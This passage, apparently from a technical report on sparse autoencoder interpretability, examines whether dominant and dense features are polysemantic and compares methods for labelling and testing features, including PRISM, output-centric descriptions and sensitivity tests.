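The overall gap is small. The judge answered 20 questions about each feature and got about 12.4 right for dominant features and 12.8 for the others. The standardised effect size (Cohen's d) is 0.28, and by convention 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. Scores varied far more between dictionaries. Those for the model OPT-125M scored 42–45% in every quarter, while one set for GPT-2 Small scored 67–70%. In another set for GPT-2 Small, the gap was reversed and the dominant quarter was 2.7 points ahead.

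Most of the main results come from models with fewer than 3 billion parameters, and the gap also doesn't appear consistently in larger ones. In three Qwen3 models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, the dominant quarter did worse in only 42–50% of the autoencoders, roughly as expected if dominance made no difference. In Gemma-2-9B, it did worse in 75%.

Firing frequency doesn't explain the gap. Dominant features fire more often, but when Zhang and Wang matched them with less dominant features of similar frequency, the gap was 2.1 points, compared with 1.6 without matching. The size of the gap depends heavily on which models are used to write and judge the labels. On six autoencoders, it ranged from 3 to 19 points as they switched between Mistral-7B and the much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol. It was largest when GPT-5.6 Sol was used for both, so the main results may understate the problem. However, these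 six autoencoders aren't typical, because their gap averaged 11 points even with the original models.

### Whether a low score means several meanings

A judge may fail to rank passages by strength even if the feature has only one meaning. For example, one dominant feature with a label about XML tags and their attributes scored zero out of 20, while guessing would get about three right. Most people would consider XML tags a single subject, but the label apparently misled the judge about which tags activate the feature most.

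Two of Zhang and Wang's checks suggest that this may be a common reason for low scores. In one, they raised the limit on label length from 15 words to 60. This should have helped dominant features more than other features if the dominant ones had several clear meanings that didn't fit into a short label. But on 28 autoencoders, the score gap between the two groups was 4.5 points with the 15-word limit and 4.8 with the 60-word limit. Dominant features could still have secondary meanings at weaker activations, because the labelling model was given only the strongest examples.

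The other check used a yes-or-no test of whether a feature fires on a marked token. On two autoencoders where the ranking test had found gaps of 11.8 and 9.5 points, the yes-or-no test found almost no gap. Zhang and Wang conclude that yes-or-no tests miss the problem, and such tests do ignore how strongly a feature fires. When the researchers swapped "high" and "middle" in the correct labels of 80 artificial features, the correct label scored higher than the swapped one for all 80 on the ranking test, but for at most 22 on yes-or-no methods.

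But these results may also mean that labels predict where dominant features fire about as well as they do for other features, and fail mainly at predicting how strongly they fire. If a label missed an unrelated second meaning, that should cause errors in both tests. The ranking test is therefore better evidence that how strongly dominant features fire is hard to describe than that these features respond to more subjects.

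Artificial data with known concepts allow a more direct check. Zhang and Wang trained 105 autoencoders on mixtures of 128 concepts and measured how much more strongly each feature correlated with its best-matching concept than with its second-best. A small difference suggests that the feature responds to both. In 71 of the autoencoders, this difference was significantly smaller for the dominant quarter of features, which makes them look more mixed. But in a related analysis, dominant features also matched their best concept more closely than other features did, with an average correlation of 0.45 compared with 0.27, which makes them look cleaner.

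A further check asks how consistently one concept is present when a feature fires. If the concept is present on a share $r$ of the feature's firings and a share $p$ of all inputs, the score is

$$\frac{r-p}{1-p}$$

The score is 1 if the feature never fires without the concept, and 0 if the two are unrelated. Across 210 autoencoders, dominant features scored consistently lower (0.08–0.09) than the rest (0.10–0.11), but all the scores were poor. If a concept is present on 10% of inputs, scores of 0.085 and 0.105 mean the concept is present on about 18% and 19% of the feature's firings, respectively. The features in these artificial dictionaries matched individual concepts so weakly that the dictionaries may be a poor guide to those for language models.

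### Feature sharding

Dominant features also tend to have more near-duplicates. Zhang and Wang count two features as redundant if their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In the median autoencoder, features in the dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many redundant partners as the average active feature.

Some redundant features never fire together. In one dictionary for Pythia-160M, one feature fires on "they" and another on "he" and "she", although their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.76. Zhang and Wang call this feature sharding, meaning that the dictionary has split one direction between features that fire in different contexts. Someone who reads only the activating examples would count two clean features, even though the similar decoder directions might mean that the dictionary stores one concept twice.

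About a fifth of the redundant pairs fired at largely separate positions, but this alone doesn't show sharding. GPT-5.6 Sol examined such pairs and consistently identified two subclasses of one broader concept in 15.8% of them. For about half of the pairs, it didn't have enough evidence to judge.

### Features that fire often

Features that fire on more than 10% of tokens are another important set. *Jumping Ahead* found them hard to interpret, but they aren't necessarily polysemantic. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025), Sun, Stolfo and colleagues found that these dense features often come in pairs with opposite decoder directions. When they removed the space spanned by dense features from the model's activity and trained new dictionaries, few new dense features appeared. This suggests that dense features reflect something in the model itself and are not just accidents of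 dictionary training.

Some of these features track a token's position in the text, and others mark parts of speech or help regulate the model's confidence in its predictions. Passages that activate a position feature may share no topic, so a reader looking for a common topic could easily mistake the feature for a polysemantic one. A reader could make the same mistake with a feature that adjusts the model's confidence, because its role is visible only in its effect on the output.

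### Features with the largest effect on predictions

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured each feature's importance by setting that feature alone to zero and recording how much worse the model's predictions became. They studied ten models whose middle layers contain massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few dimensions on a few tokens, often including the first token. These values help the model control attention. They are so large that a single direction, the first principal component, accounts for 70–99.9% of the variance in the model's activations.

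Because a dictionary can rebuild this component in many different ways, the features it uses are partly arbitrary. Suppose a token's vector is $10v$, where $v$ is the direction of the first principal component, and $u$ is any direction at right angles to it. Both have length one. A single feature along $v$ can rebuild the vector at strength 10, but so can two features that each point halfway between $v$ and either $u$ or $-u$:

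$$10v = 7.07\,\frac{v+u}{\sqrt{2}} + 7.07\,\frac{v-u}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The $u$ parts of the two features cancel, so removing one feature leaves the model with a large spurious signal along $u$. In four models, removing only the part of a feature's contribution outside the first component did 88–100% as much damage as removing the whole feature. The feature may therefore seem very important even though the choice of $u$ was arbitrary.

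A dictionary trained from a different random starting point will probably use a different $u$. In GPT-2, on average, 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in a second dictionary, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. An activity penalty largely prevents this because it is higher for the two features in the example, whose strengths total 14.1, than for the single feature, which has a strength of 10. In Delisle and Tan's ReLU dictionaries, which used such a penalty, 95–100% of the most important features had a match.

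They also tested labels for the 100 most important features in each of eight models. One language model wrote the labels, and another, the judge, used them to distinguish passages on which the feature fired from passages on which it didn't. The score is the probability that the judge rates a random passage on which the feature fired above a random one on which it didn't, so 0.5 is chance. In Pythia-1.4B, labels by Qwen2.5-32B scored only 0.55 with Mistral-Small-24B as the judge. They then trained a dictionary on the same activity with the first principal component removed, and labels for its 100 most important features scored 0.73. With the two language models' roles swapped, the original dictionary scored 0.67 and the new one 0.74.

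Scores also rose for GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and the other two Pythia models tested, but fell for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. The comparison uses different sets of features, so it does not show that any individual feature became cleaner. But it suggests that in some models, many of the most influential features are hard to label because they help rebuild one very large direction, not because they combine several subjects.

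These features make up only about 1% of those that fire regularly, so they barely affect an average over a whole dictionary. They could matter more in Zhang and Wang's dominant quarter, where they would make up about 4% of features if it contained all of them. If they also scored 17%, the level of chance, instead of the 64.1% that less dominant features average, they would lower the quarter's average by about 1.9 points, which is most of the 2.3-point gap. Nobody has tested this, and it can't be the whole explanation, because scores in BatchTopK dictionaries rise steadily from the most dominant quarter to the least (61.5%, 65.2%, 67.1% and 69.9%). A small group of unusual features in the first quarter would not affect the other three.

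### Whether the measures can be trusted

Most of these results depend on label scores, which measure how predictable a feature is, not how many concepts it represents. As Zhang and Wang point out, a feature with five unrelated meanings can score well if its label lists all five.

A feature can also score well without representing anything the model has learned. In 2025, Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained dictionaries on models with random weights and got label scores similar to those for trained models (*Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*). This can happen because a random model still starts by giving each token its own vector, so a dictionary can learn a feature that fires only on "Tuesday", which is easy to label. High scores show that a dictionary has many predictable features, but not that it has separated the concepts a model uses.

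Mencattini and colleagues audited nine metrics from SAEBench, including its automated interpretability score. Their theory predicts a trade-off between the number of active features, reconstruction error and polysemanticity. They looked for pairs of autoencoders in which one was at least as good as the other on both number of active features and reconstruction error, and better on at least one. They expected that autoencoder to be more polysemantic, since its advantage should have come from mixing concepts.

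For Top-K autoencoders on Gemma, the interpretability score contradicted this prediction in 89% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance. A score based on removing dangerous knowledge contradicted it in 76% of pairs, and the best metric, which tests how well a few features can classify text, did so in 35%. For ReLU autoencoders, all but one metric tended to contradict the prediction.

But the theorem behind the audit concerns the best value any autoencoder could achieve within given limits, so it doesn't predict how two particular trained autoencoders should compare. The next table shows two hypothetical autoencoders whose true polysemanticity we know.

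| Autoencoder | Active features | Reconstruction error | Polysemanticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| B | 60 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

B is worse on every count, perhaps because its training went badly. A perfect metric would give B a higher polysemanticity score, and the audit would count this as an error. Yet the pair is consistent with the theorem. A also meets B's looser limits, so the lowest polysemanticity achievable within them is still at most 0.1.

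The audit would be fair if no autoencoder could improve on one measure without getting worse on another. Real autoencoders vary in how well they are trained, and SAEBench's Gemma collection includes three dictionary sizes. A larger dictionary can have fewer active features, lower reconstruction error and less need to mix concepts than a smaller one. If the audit compared dictionaries of different sizes, some of the judgments it counted as errors may be correct.

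The theorem's guarantee holds for any property of a dictionary. If the audit tested only that guarantee, every metric would pass, even one that assigned scores at random.

Sparsity may be a simpler explanation for the 89% figure. In SAEBench's Gemma and Pythia collections, Zhang and Wang found that autoencoders that better preserved the model's predictions tended to have lower interpretability scores (rank correlation −0.66). Such autoencoders usually have more active features. If features are easier to label when fewer are active, the score will tend to favor the sparser autoencoder in each of the audit's pairs, whether or not its features mix concepts.

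## How to name and describe a feature with several meanings

A label's score shows how well the label predicts when the feature fires on one set of test passages. Researchers usually write the label from the feature's strongest examples and test it against random text, and both choices can hide mistakes. Newer methods draw examples from more of the activation range, give a feature several labels, look at what the feature adds to the output, or test the label on new text.

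### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* credits Bills and colleagues with the example of a unit that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". A label that covers every use of "stop" still gets a high score. Suppose the word occurs 1,000 times in a text and the unit fires on 100 of those occurrences. The label's specificity is 100%, because "stop" is present whenever the unit fires, but its sensitivity is 10%.

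Testing a label on random passages rarely reveals that it is too broad. Suppose a judge sees 50 passages on which the unit fires and 50 random passages on which it doesn't, and only one of the random passages contains "stop". Using the broad label, the judge would classify 99 of the 100 passages correctly. If all 50 inactive passages contained "stop", the judge would classify only half of the 100 correctly.

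In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) also point out that a random passage seldom contains the same word in a different context, because most features fire on less than 0.1% of text. They suggest using passages that activate other features with similar decoder directions. Delisle and Tan added up to 50 such passages per feature to their tests.

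The OpenAI researchers found it too expensive to check a label's sensitivity with GPT-4, so they used a cheaper method that describes a feature by patterns of tokens. For each activating passage, a program finds the shortest ending of the passage that still activates the feature at half strength or more. It then replaces tokens with padding to find which ones matter. For the "stop" unit, this should recover the two phrases and leave out other uses of the word. But the patterns can be too narrow. For one feature, 97% of the firings they predicted were correct, but they predicted only 56% of the actual firings.

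A label's breadth can also depend on the explainer, the language model that writes it. Neuronpedia, a website that publishes labels and examples for public dictionaries, lists two labels for feature 5148 in layer 5 of GPT-2 Small. With the same labelling method, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote "medical terms and conditions related to secondary aspects or treatments", while GPT-4o mini wrote "references to secondary effects or secondary conditions related to various topics". The tokens the feature promotes most include "secondary", "arily" and "schooling". These fit secondary schools as well as secondary infections, so the feature may simply detect the word "secondary". Testing it on sentences about secondary schools and secondary colours would help to decide, because it shouldn't fire on them if the medical label is right.

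### Sampling from the whole range of strengths

Paulo and colleagues tested whether labels improve when the explainer sees weaker examples too. They showed the explainer, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, 40 32-token passages per feature and chose the passages in three ways. A judge then tested each label on 100 active passages, ten from each activation decile, and 100 inactive ones. In one test, the judge decided whether the marked tokens activate the feature, and in the other, whether the passage as a whole does. The table gives the median accuracy over more than 500 features.

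| Passages shown to the explainer | Marked tokens | Whole passages |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest only | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Random firings | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Spread evenly over activation levels | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| None (a label from another feature) | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Wider sampling improves labels only slightly on average, but it changes the errors they make. Labels from the strongest examples were better at rejecting passages where the feature was inactive, but missed more passages where it was active, especially in the weakest activation deciles. Paulo and colleagues call these misses low sensitivity because they treat the label as a detector of the feature. In this report's terms, the label has low specificity because the feature often fires where the label doesn't apply.

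A feature's description can improve when it is based on examples from the feature's whole activation range, not just the strongest ones. An explainer given only the strongest examples of one feature described the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects. When given examples from the whole range, it also mentioned "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy, and accuracy on whole passages rose from 0.74 to 0.93. The feature may have only one meaning, as a detector of words that begin with "buff", although a reader might count buffers and Buffy as two.

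A wider sample can make a label less accurate. Another feature's strongest examples led to a label about food, often leftovers, which was right 89% of the time in both tests. The wider sample led to a vague label about words near prepositions and articles, which was right 54% of the time on whole passages, hardly better than chance. The explainer had to find one pattern in all 40 passages, and the weaker ones seem to have obscured the pattern in the strong ones.

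Delisle and Tan compromised by using up to ten of the strongest examples and five from each quarter of the non-zero activations. This keeps the strong pattern visible, but a secondary meaning confined to the weakest quarter would appear in only five of 30 passages. Separate labels for strong and weak examples would avoid this conflict. If the weak examples have nothing in common, the feature gets one label and a note that its weak activations are unexplained.

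More passages or a better writer would probably not improve the labels much. Going from 10 passages to 40 raised accuracy on marked tokens from 0.73 to 0.76, and going to 60 did not raise it further. Labels that people wrote for 100 features scored about the same as Llama's. Longer labels are not an obvious remedy either, since they did not narrow the gap in Zhang and Wang's ranking test.

A label can also identify the right words but the wrong contexts. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature labelled as verbs that link a subject to additional information. The label scored 0.90 on marked tokens but only 0.43 on whole passages. The feature fires on "is" in sentences such as "this is technically correct syntax", but the judge also predicted that it would fire on other sentences with linking verbs. A useful label would have to name both the word and the context.

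### Several labels for one feature

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* gives each feature five labels instead of one. The method has these steps:

1. Run the model on web text in excerpts of 512 tokens and rank the excerpts by the feature's average activation. Take 1,000 excerpts, evenly spaced through the top 1%.
2. Turn each excerpt into a vector with a sentence-embedding model, so that excerpts on similar subjects have similar vectors.
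3. Sort the vectors into five clusters with k-means, an algorithm that puts each vector in the cluster with the nearest centre.
4. Show Gemini 1.5 Pro the 20 most active excerpts in each cluster, with the most active tokens marked, and have it write a short label.
5. Have Gemini write ten new texts for each label and compare the feature's activation on them with its activation on 1,000 control texts.

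The comparison gives a score called the AUC:

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{\text{pairs in which the new text activates the feature more than the control}}{\text{all pairs of a new text and a control}}$$

A label scores 1 if its texts always activate the feature more than the controls do. The researchers applied the method to about 60 neurons or features in each of four models and compared it with methods that write a single label. The single labels for GPT-2 XL come from OpenAI's 2023 project, and those for the other models come from *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025), which combines activating examples with effects on the output.

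| Units | Best of PRISM's five labels | Average of the five | Other method's single label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 Small features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma Scope features | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

PRISM's best label for GPT-2 XL neurons scores 21 points higher than the older method's label, but PRISM generated five labels per neuron and the older method generated one. When the researchers gave each neuron five labels that belonged to other neurons, the average score was 0.52, but the best of the five scored 0.65, about the same as one real label from the older method (0.64). A fair test would use five labels from both methods, or compare PRISM's average with the older method's single label. PRISM leads by only one point on the second comparison.

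The scores also give limited support to the idea that these neurons have five meanings. If the best label averages 0.85 and all five average 0.65, the other four must average 0.60. The same calculation for the irrelevant labels gives 0.49. The other labels therefore carry some information, but most fit much worse than the best one.

For sparse autoencoder features, even the best of five labels scores no better than the other method's single label. The formula may make these scores too low. As the paper writes it, a tie counts as a failure, and two texts tie whenever the feature fires on neither. Suppose a feature fires on 60% of the texts written for its label and on 5% of the controls, with similar strengths. The formula gives about 0.59, while counting each tie as half a success, as is usual, would give about 0.78. Ties are rare for neurons, which almost always have some activation, so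 the scores for neurons and features may not be comparable.

PRISM's cut-off at the top 1% of excerpts favours meanings that activate the feature strongly. In the bridges example, an excerpt with one bridge at strength 7 ranks above an excerpt with three monuments at 1.5 each. But the ranking uses the average strength over the excerpt, so an excerpt with six monuments (9 in total) would rank above the one with the bridge.

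The effect of the cut-off also depends on how often a feature fires. Feature 5148 fires on 0.014% of tokens, so at most about 7% of 512-token excerpts can contain a firing, and the top 1% of excerpts covers at least a seventh of those that do. If it fired a tenth as often, fewer than 1% of excerpts would contain a firing. The sample would then include every excerpt in which the feature fires, however weakly, and some in which it doesn't fire. A cluster of excerpts without firings would provide no information about the feature.

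The researchers also tried lower activation ranges on GPT-2 XL. The best label scored 0.85 for the top quarter of activations and between 0.69 and 0.74 for the other three quarters. These lower scores don't show that weaker examples are less meaningful. The score is higher when a label's texts activate the neuron more than ordinary text does, so a correct label for the weakest quarter should score low.

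K-means also returns five clusters whether a feature has one meaning or ten. For one neuron, nearly all the labels mention units of time, so a reader can see that they amount to one meaning. In a small check, one of the paper's researchers labelled the clusters for six cases without seeing Gemini's labels, and their judgements of polysemanticity correlated highly with PRISM's measure of label similarity. Similar labels can still all be wrong. The Gemma Scope features had the most similar labels of the four sets but also the lowest label scores.

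A stricter version of PRISM would keep a label only if its texts activate the feature more than texts for borrowed labels do, and would merge labels that describe the same texts. Repeating the procedure for each activation decile could then reveal weak meanings.

### Describing what a feature adds to the output

Labels for activating text leave out what the feature does once it fires. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe two ways to find out. The cheaper one takes the feature's decoder direction $d$ and computes

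$$w = W_U\,\text{LayerNorm}(d)$$

where LayerNorm is the model's final rescaling step and $W_U$ is the matrix that turns the model's last vector into a score for every token. The explainer then writes a label from the 50 tokens that the feature promotes most and the 50 that it suppresses most. The other method holds the feature at a high value on 32 random prompts and records which tokens' scores change most on average.

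The researchers tested each label against both what activates the feature and how the feature affects the model's output. For the input test, Gemini wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, and the label passed if the first group had the higher average activation. For the output test, the researchers amplified the feature while the model wrote text, did the same with two other features, and asked a judge which of the three sets of text matched the label, so a random guess would be right a third of the time.

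For residual stream features in Gemma-2 2B, labels based on activating examples passed the output test 49% of the time, compared with 55–57% for labels based on output information. On the input test, labels based only on activating examples passed about 57% of the time, and those based only on output information passed 53%. Labels passed 67% of the time when the explainer saw both activating examples and promoted tokens. Knowing which tokens a feature promotes therefore helps to predict what activates it, probably because it narrows down the possible readings of the examples.

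Output labels can also describe features with no known activating example. Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote prompts for 1,850 such features, using the tokens each feature promotes or suppresses. The prompts activated 62% of the residual stream features but only 9% of the MLP output features. The method works less well for features with no natural expression in words, such as those for a token's position.

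Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, argue that labels from activating text are only correlational. Such a label can describe the examples correctly without showing what would change in the model if the feature were inactive. They instead describe a feature from the weights, using the encoder direction to find the input tokens most likely to activate it and the decoder direction to find the output tokens it promotes.

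A feature passes their test if its ten highest-scoring tokens are similar in spelling and meaning and the scores concentrate on a few tokens. About a quarter of the features in Gemma-2 passed on the output side. That share depends on the cut-offs, which they took from the middle of the distribution in one layer. In the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, many features had coherent input tokens, but almost none had coherent output tokens. In the last layer, more than half had coherent output tokens.

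Liu and Deng then checked the output predictions by removing features. They paired each feature that had passed with one that had not, matched for size and active on the same token. In 88 to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer and model, removing the first changed the score of its top token more than removing the second. This supports their claim that the weights identify real effects, but they tested each feature only on the prompt that activates it most, so weak responses may not have the same effect. Their criticism is also strongest as an argument for adding a second description, since someone using a feature as an alarm still needs to know which inputs set it off.

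### When the input and output meanings disagree

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the input and output labels of 100 Gemma features whose labels had passed both tests. The two labels were similar for 41% of the features. For 23%, the output label was a broader version of the input label. For another 23%, the labels described different aspects that made sense together, and for 13% they had no clear relation.

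When the labels differ, it makes sense to try combining them first. One feature fires on text about competition in finance and business and promotes words about war. Either label alone would be misleading, but together they suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". Without combining the labels, someone who found the words about war first might have recorded business as an unrelated secondary meaning.

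If many kinds of input lead to one kind of output, the feature is usually better named after its output. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation, although the texts that activate it have no simple description. More generally, features whose input labels scored poorly tended to have slightly better output labels. Such a feature could look polysemantic in a list of examples but have only one kind of effect on the output. Tigges and colleagues' modes follow the same principle for neurons.

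If no combined label makes sense, both labels should stay, marked "input" and "output". The input label is the one needed for monitoring a topic, and the output label is the one needed for steering the model.

The output side may have no single description either, because later layers can turn a feature's fixed direction into different predictions. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, measured this in Gemma-2-2B. They removed one feature at a time from many different texts and recorded the change in every token's score. If $\Delta_i$ is the change on text $i$, the consistency over $n$ texts is the average cosine between pairs of changes:

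$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq k} \cos(\Delta_i, \Delta_k)$$

A value of 1 means that removing the feature always shifts the predictions in the same direction. Hoang and colleagues found that this is rare. Features for facts, such as which country a city is in, more often had effects confined to a few directions. Features active in copying and rule-following tasks mostly had scattered effects, because the right output depends on what the model has to copy.

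Those scattered effects can still matter a lot. In one task, the model had to find a group of words in the prompt and give the label that went with it. Removing nine features together cut its accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine other similarly active features left it at 93.6% on average. A list of promoted words would describe such features badly, so a label for the operation, such as "finds the matching example", would be better.

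The same measurement could help test secondary meanings. Suppose we remove the "bridges" feature from ten texts about bridges and ten about monuments. If the effects are identical within each group and at right angles between the groups, $C$ is 1 within each group but 0.47 overall, because 180 of the 380 ordered pairs come from the same group. That would suggest the feature has two roles. A high value overall would suggest that the feature does the same thing for both subjects. A low value within each group would not settle whether the feature has one role or two, as with the copying features.

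### Testing a feature on new text

*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) measures sensitivity without using a label, so that a bad label can't distort the result. The researchers collect 15 short passages that activate a feature: the ten that activate it most strongly and five sampled in proportion to activation strength. GPT-4.1-mini then writes ten similar passages, and the feature's sensitivity is the share of these that activate it. In early trials, adding an automatically generated label to the prompt made the new passages less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some labels were too general.

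They applied the test to a Gemma Scope dictionary of about 1 million features. Of 1,347 features with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less. The test used only ten passages per feature, so chance could explain some of the 82. If every feature's true sensitivity were 0.8, about 44 of the 1,347 would fire on five passages or fewer. But chance can't explain the 23, because on the same assumption we would expect no features at 0.2 or less.

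To check whether the new passages were simply bad imitations, people compared passages that had failed to activate a feature with its real examples, without knowing which were which. They rated 79% of the failed passages as indistinguishable from the examples, close to the 83% for real activating text. Absorption is one likely cause of such failures, and it would also explain why average sensitivity was lower in wider dictionaries.

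These results cover only 2,061 of 10,000 sampled features, those that fired often enough and still fired when the researchers shortened the passages. The excluded features include rare ones and those that depend on long contexts. The test also mainly concerns the primary meaning, because most of the 15 passages are among the feature's strongest examples. To test a secondary meaning, one could give GPT-4.1-mini only weak examples from the proposed group. If the feature then fired on most of the new passages at about the expected strength, that would be good evidence for the secondary meaning.

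### A worked record

These methods test different things, so a feature with several meanings needs more than a name. The record below combines the methods in one format, but researchers have not agreed on it as a standard. Each entry appears beside the test that supports it, so a reader can tell a measured property from a guess.

One entry, the share of firings, requires a calculation. If a judge checks the same number of examples from each activation decile and finds that a meaning accounts for a share $r_k$ of decile $k$, its share of all firings is

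$$\frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10} r_k$$

Weighting each decile by its average activation strength instead gives the meaning's share of total activation, which can be much larger than the unweighted figure, as it was for bridges. Anyone recording a share should state which of the two it is.

The transit infrastructure feature from Claude 3 Sonnet is a useful test of the format because researchers have examined it more closely than most features. All the evidence in the table comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity*.

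| Entry | Transit infrastructure feature | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Feature 3 in the dictionary of about 1 million features, middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet | None needed |
| Primary meaning | Transit infrastructure, such as trains, ferries, tunnels and bridges | Passed for strong activations: Claude 3 Opus rated them highly consistent with the label |
| Secondary meaning | None established. Candidate: through-holes in mechanical instructions | None known |
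| Range of strengths | Strong for the primary meaning, weak for the candidate. Boundary unknown | Partial: Opus's ratings fell as activation weakened |
| Share of firings | Unknown for both | None known |
| Effect on output | The model mentions a bridge where it otherwise would not | Passed in one example, at five times the feature's maximum. Effect at ordinary strengths unknown |
| Sensitivity | Unknown | None known |

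Even the primary meaning, "transit infrastructure", could be too broad, as "stop" was. *Scaling Monosemanticity* shows five of the feature's strongest examples, which concern a bridge that every train line has to cross, an underwater tunnel, the approaches to bridges and tunnels, an aqueduct, and the Transbay Tube under San Francisco Bay. All five involve a crossing, and two contain the phrase "choke point". Opus's ratings would not reveal whether the label is too broad, because they cover only text on which the feature fires.

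The paper's basic check of sensitivity used the Golden Gate Bridge feature, which still fired strongly on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages. New passages about bus depots and ticket offices would test the transit feature better than translations would. If it fired on new passages about tunnels and ferries but not on those about depots and ticket offices, its primary meaning should change to "crossings". Through-holes might then be weak cases of that meaning, which would leave no known candidate for a secondary one.
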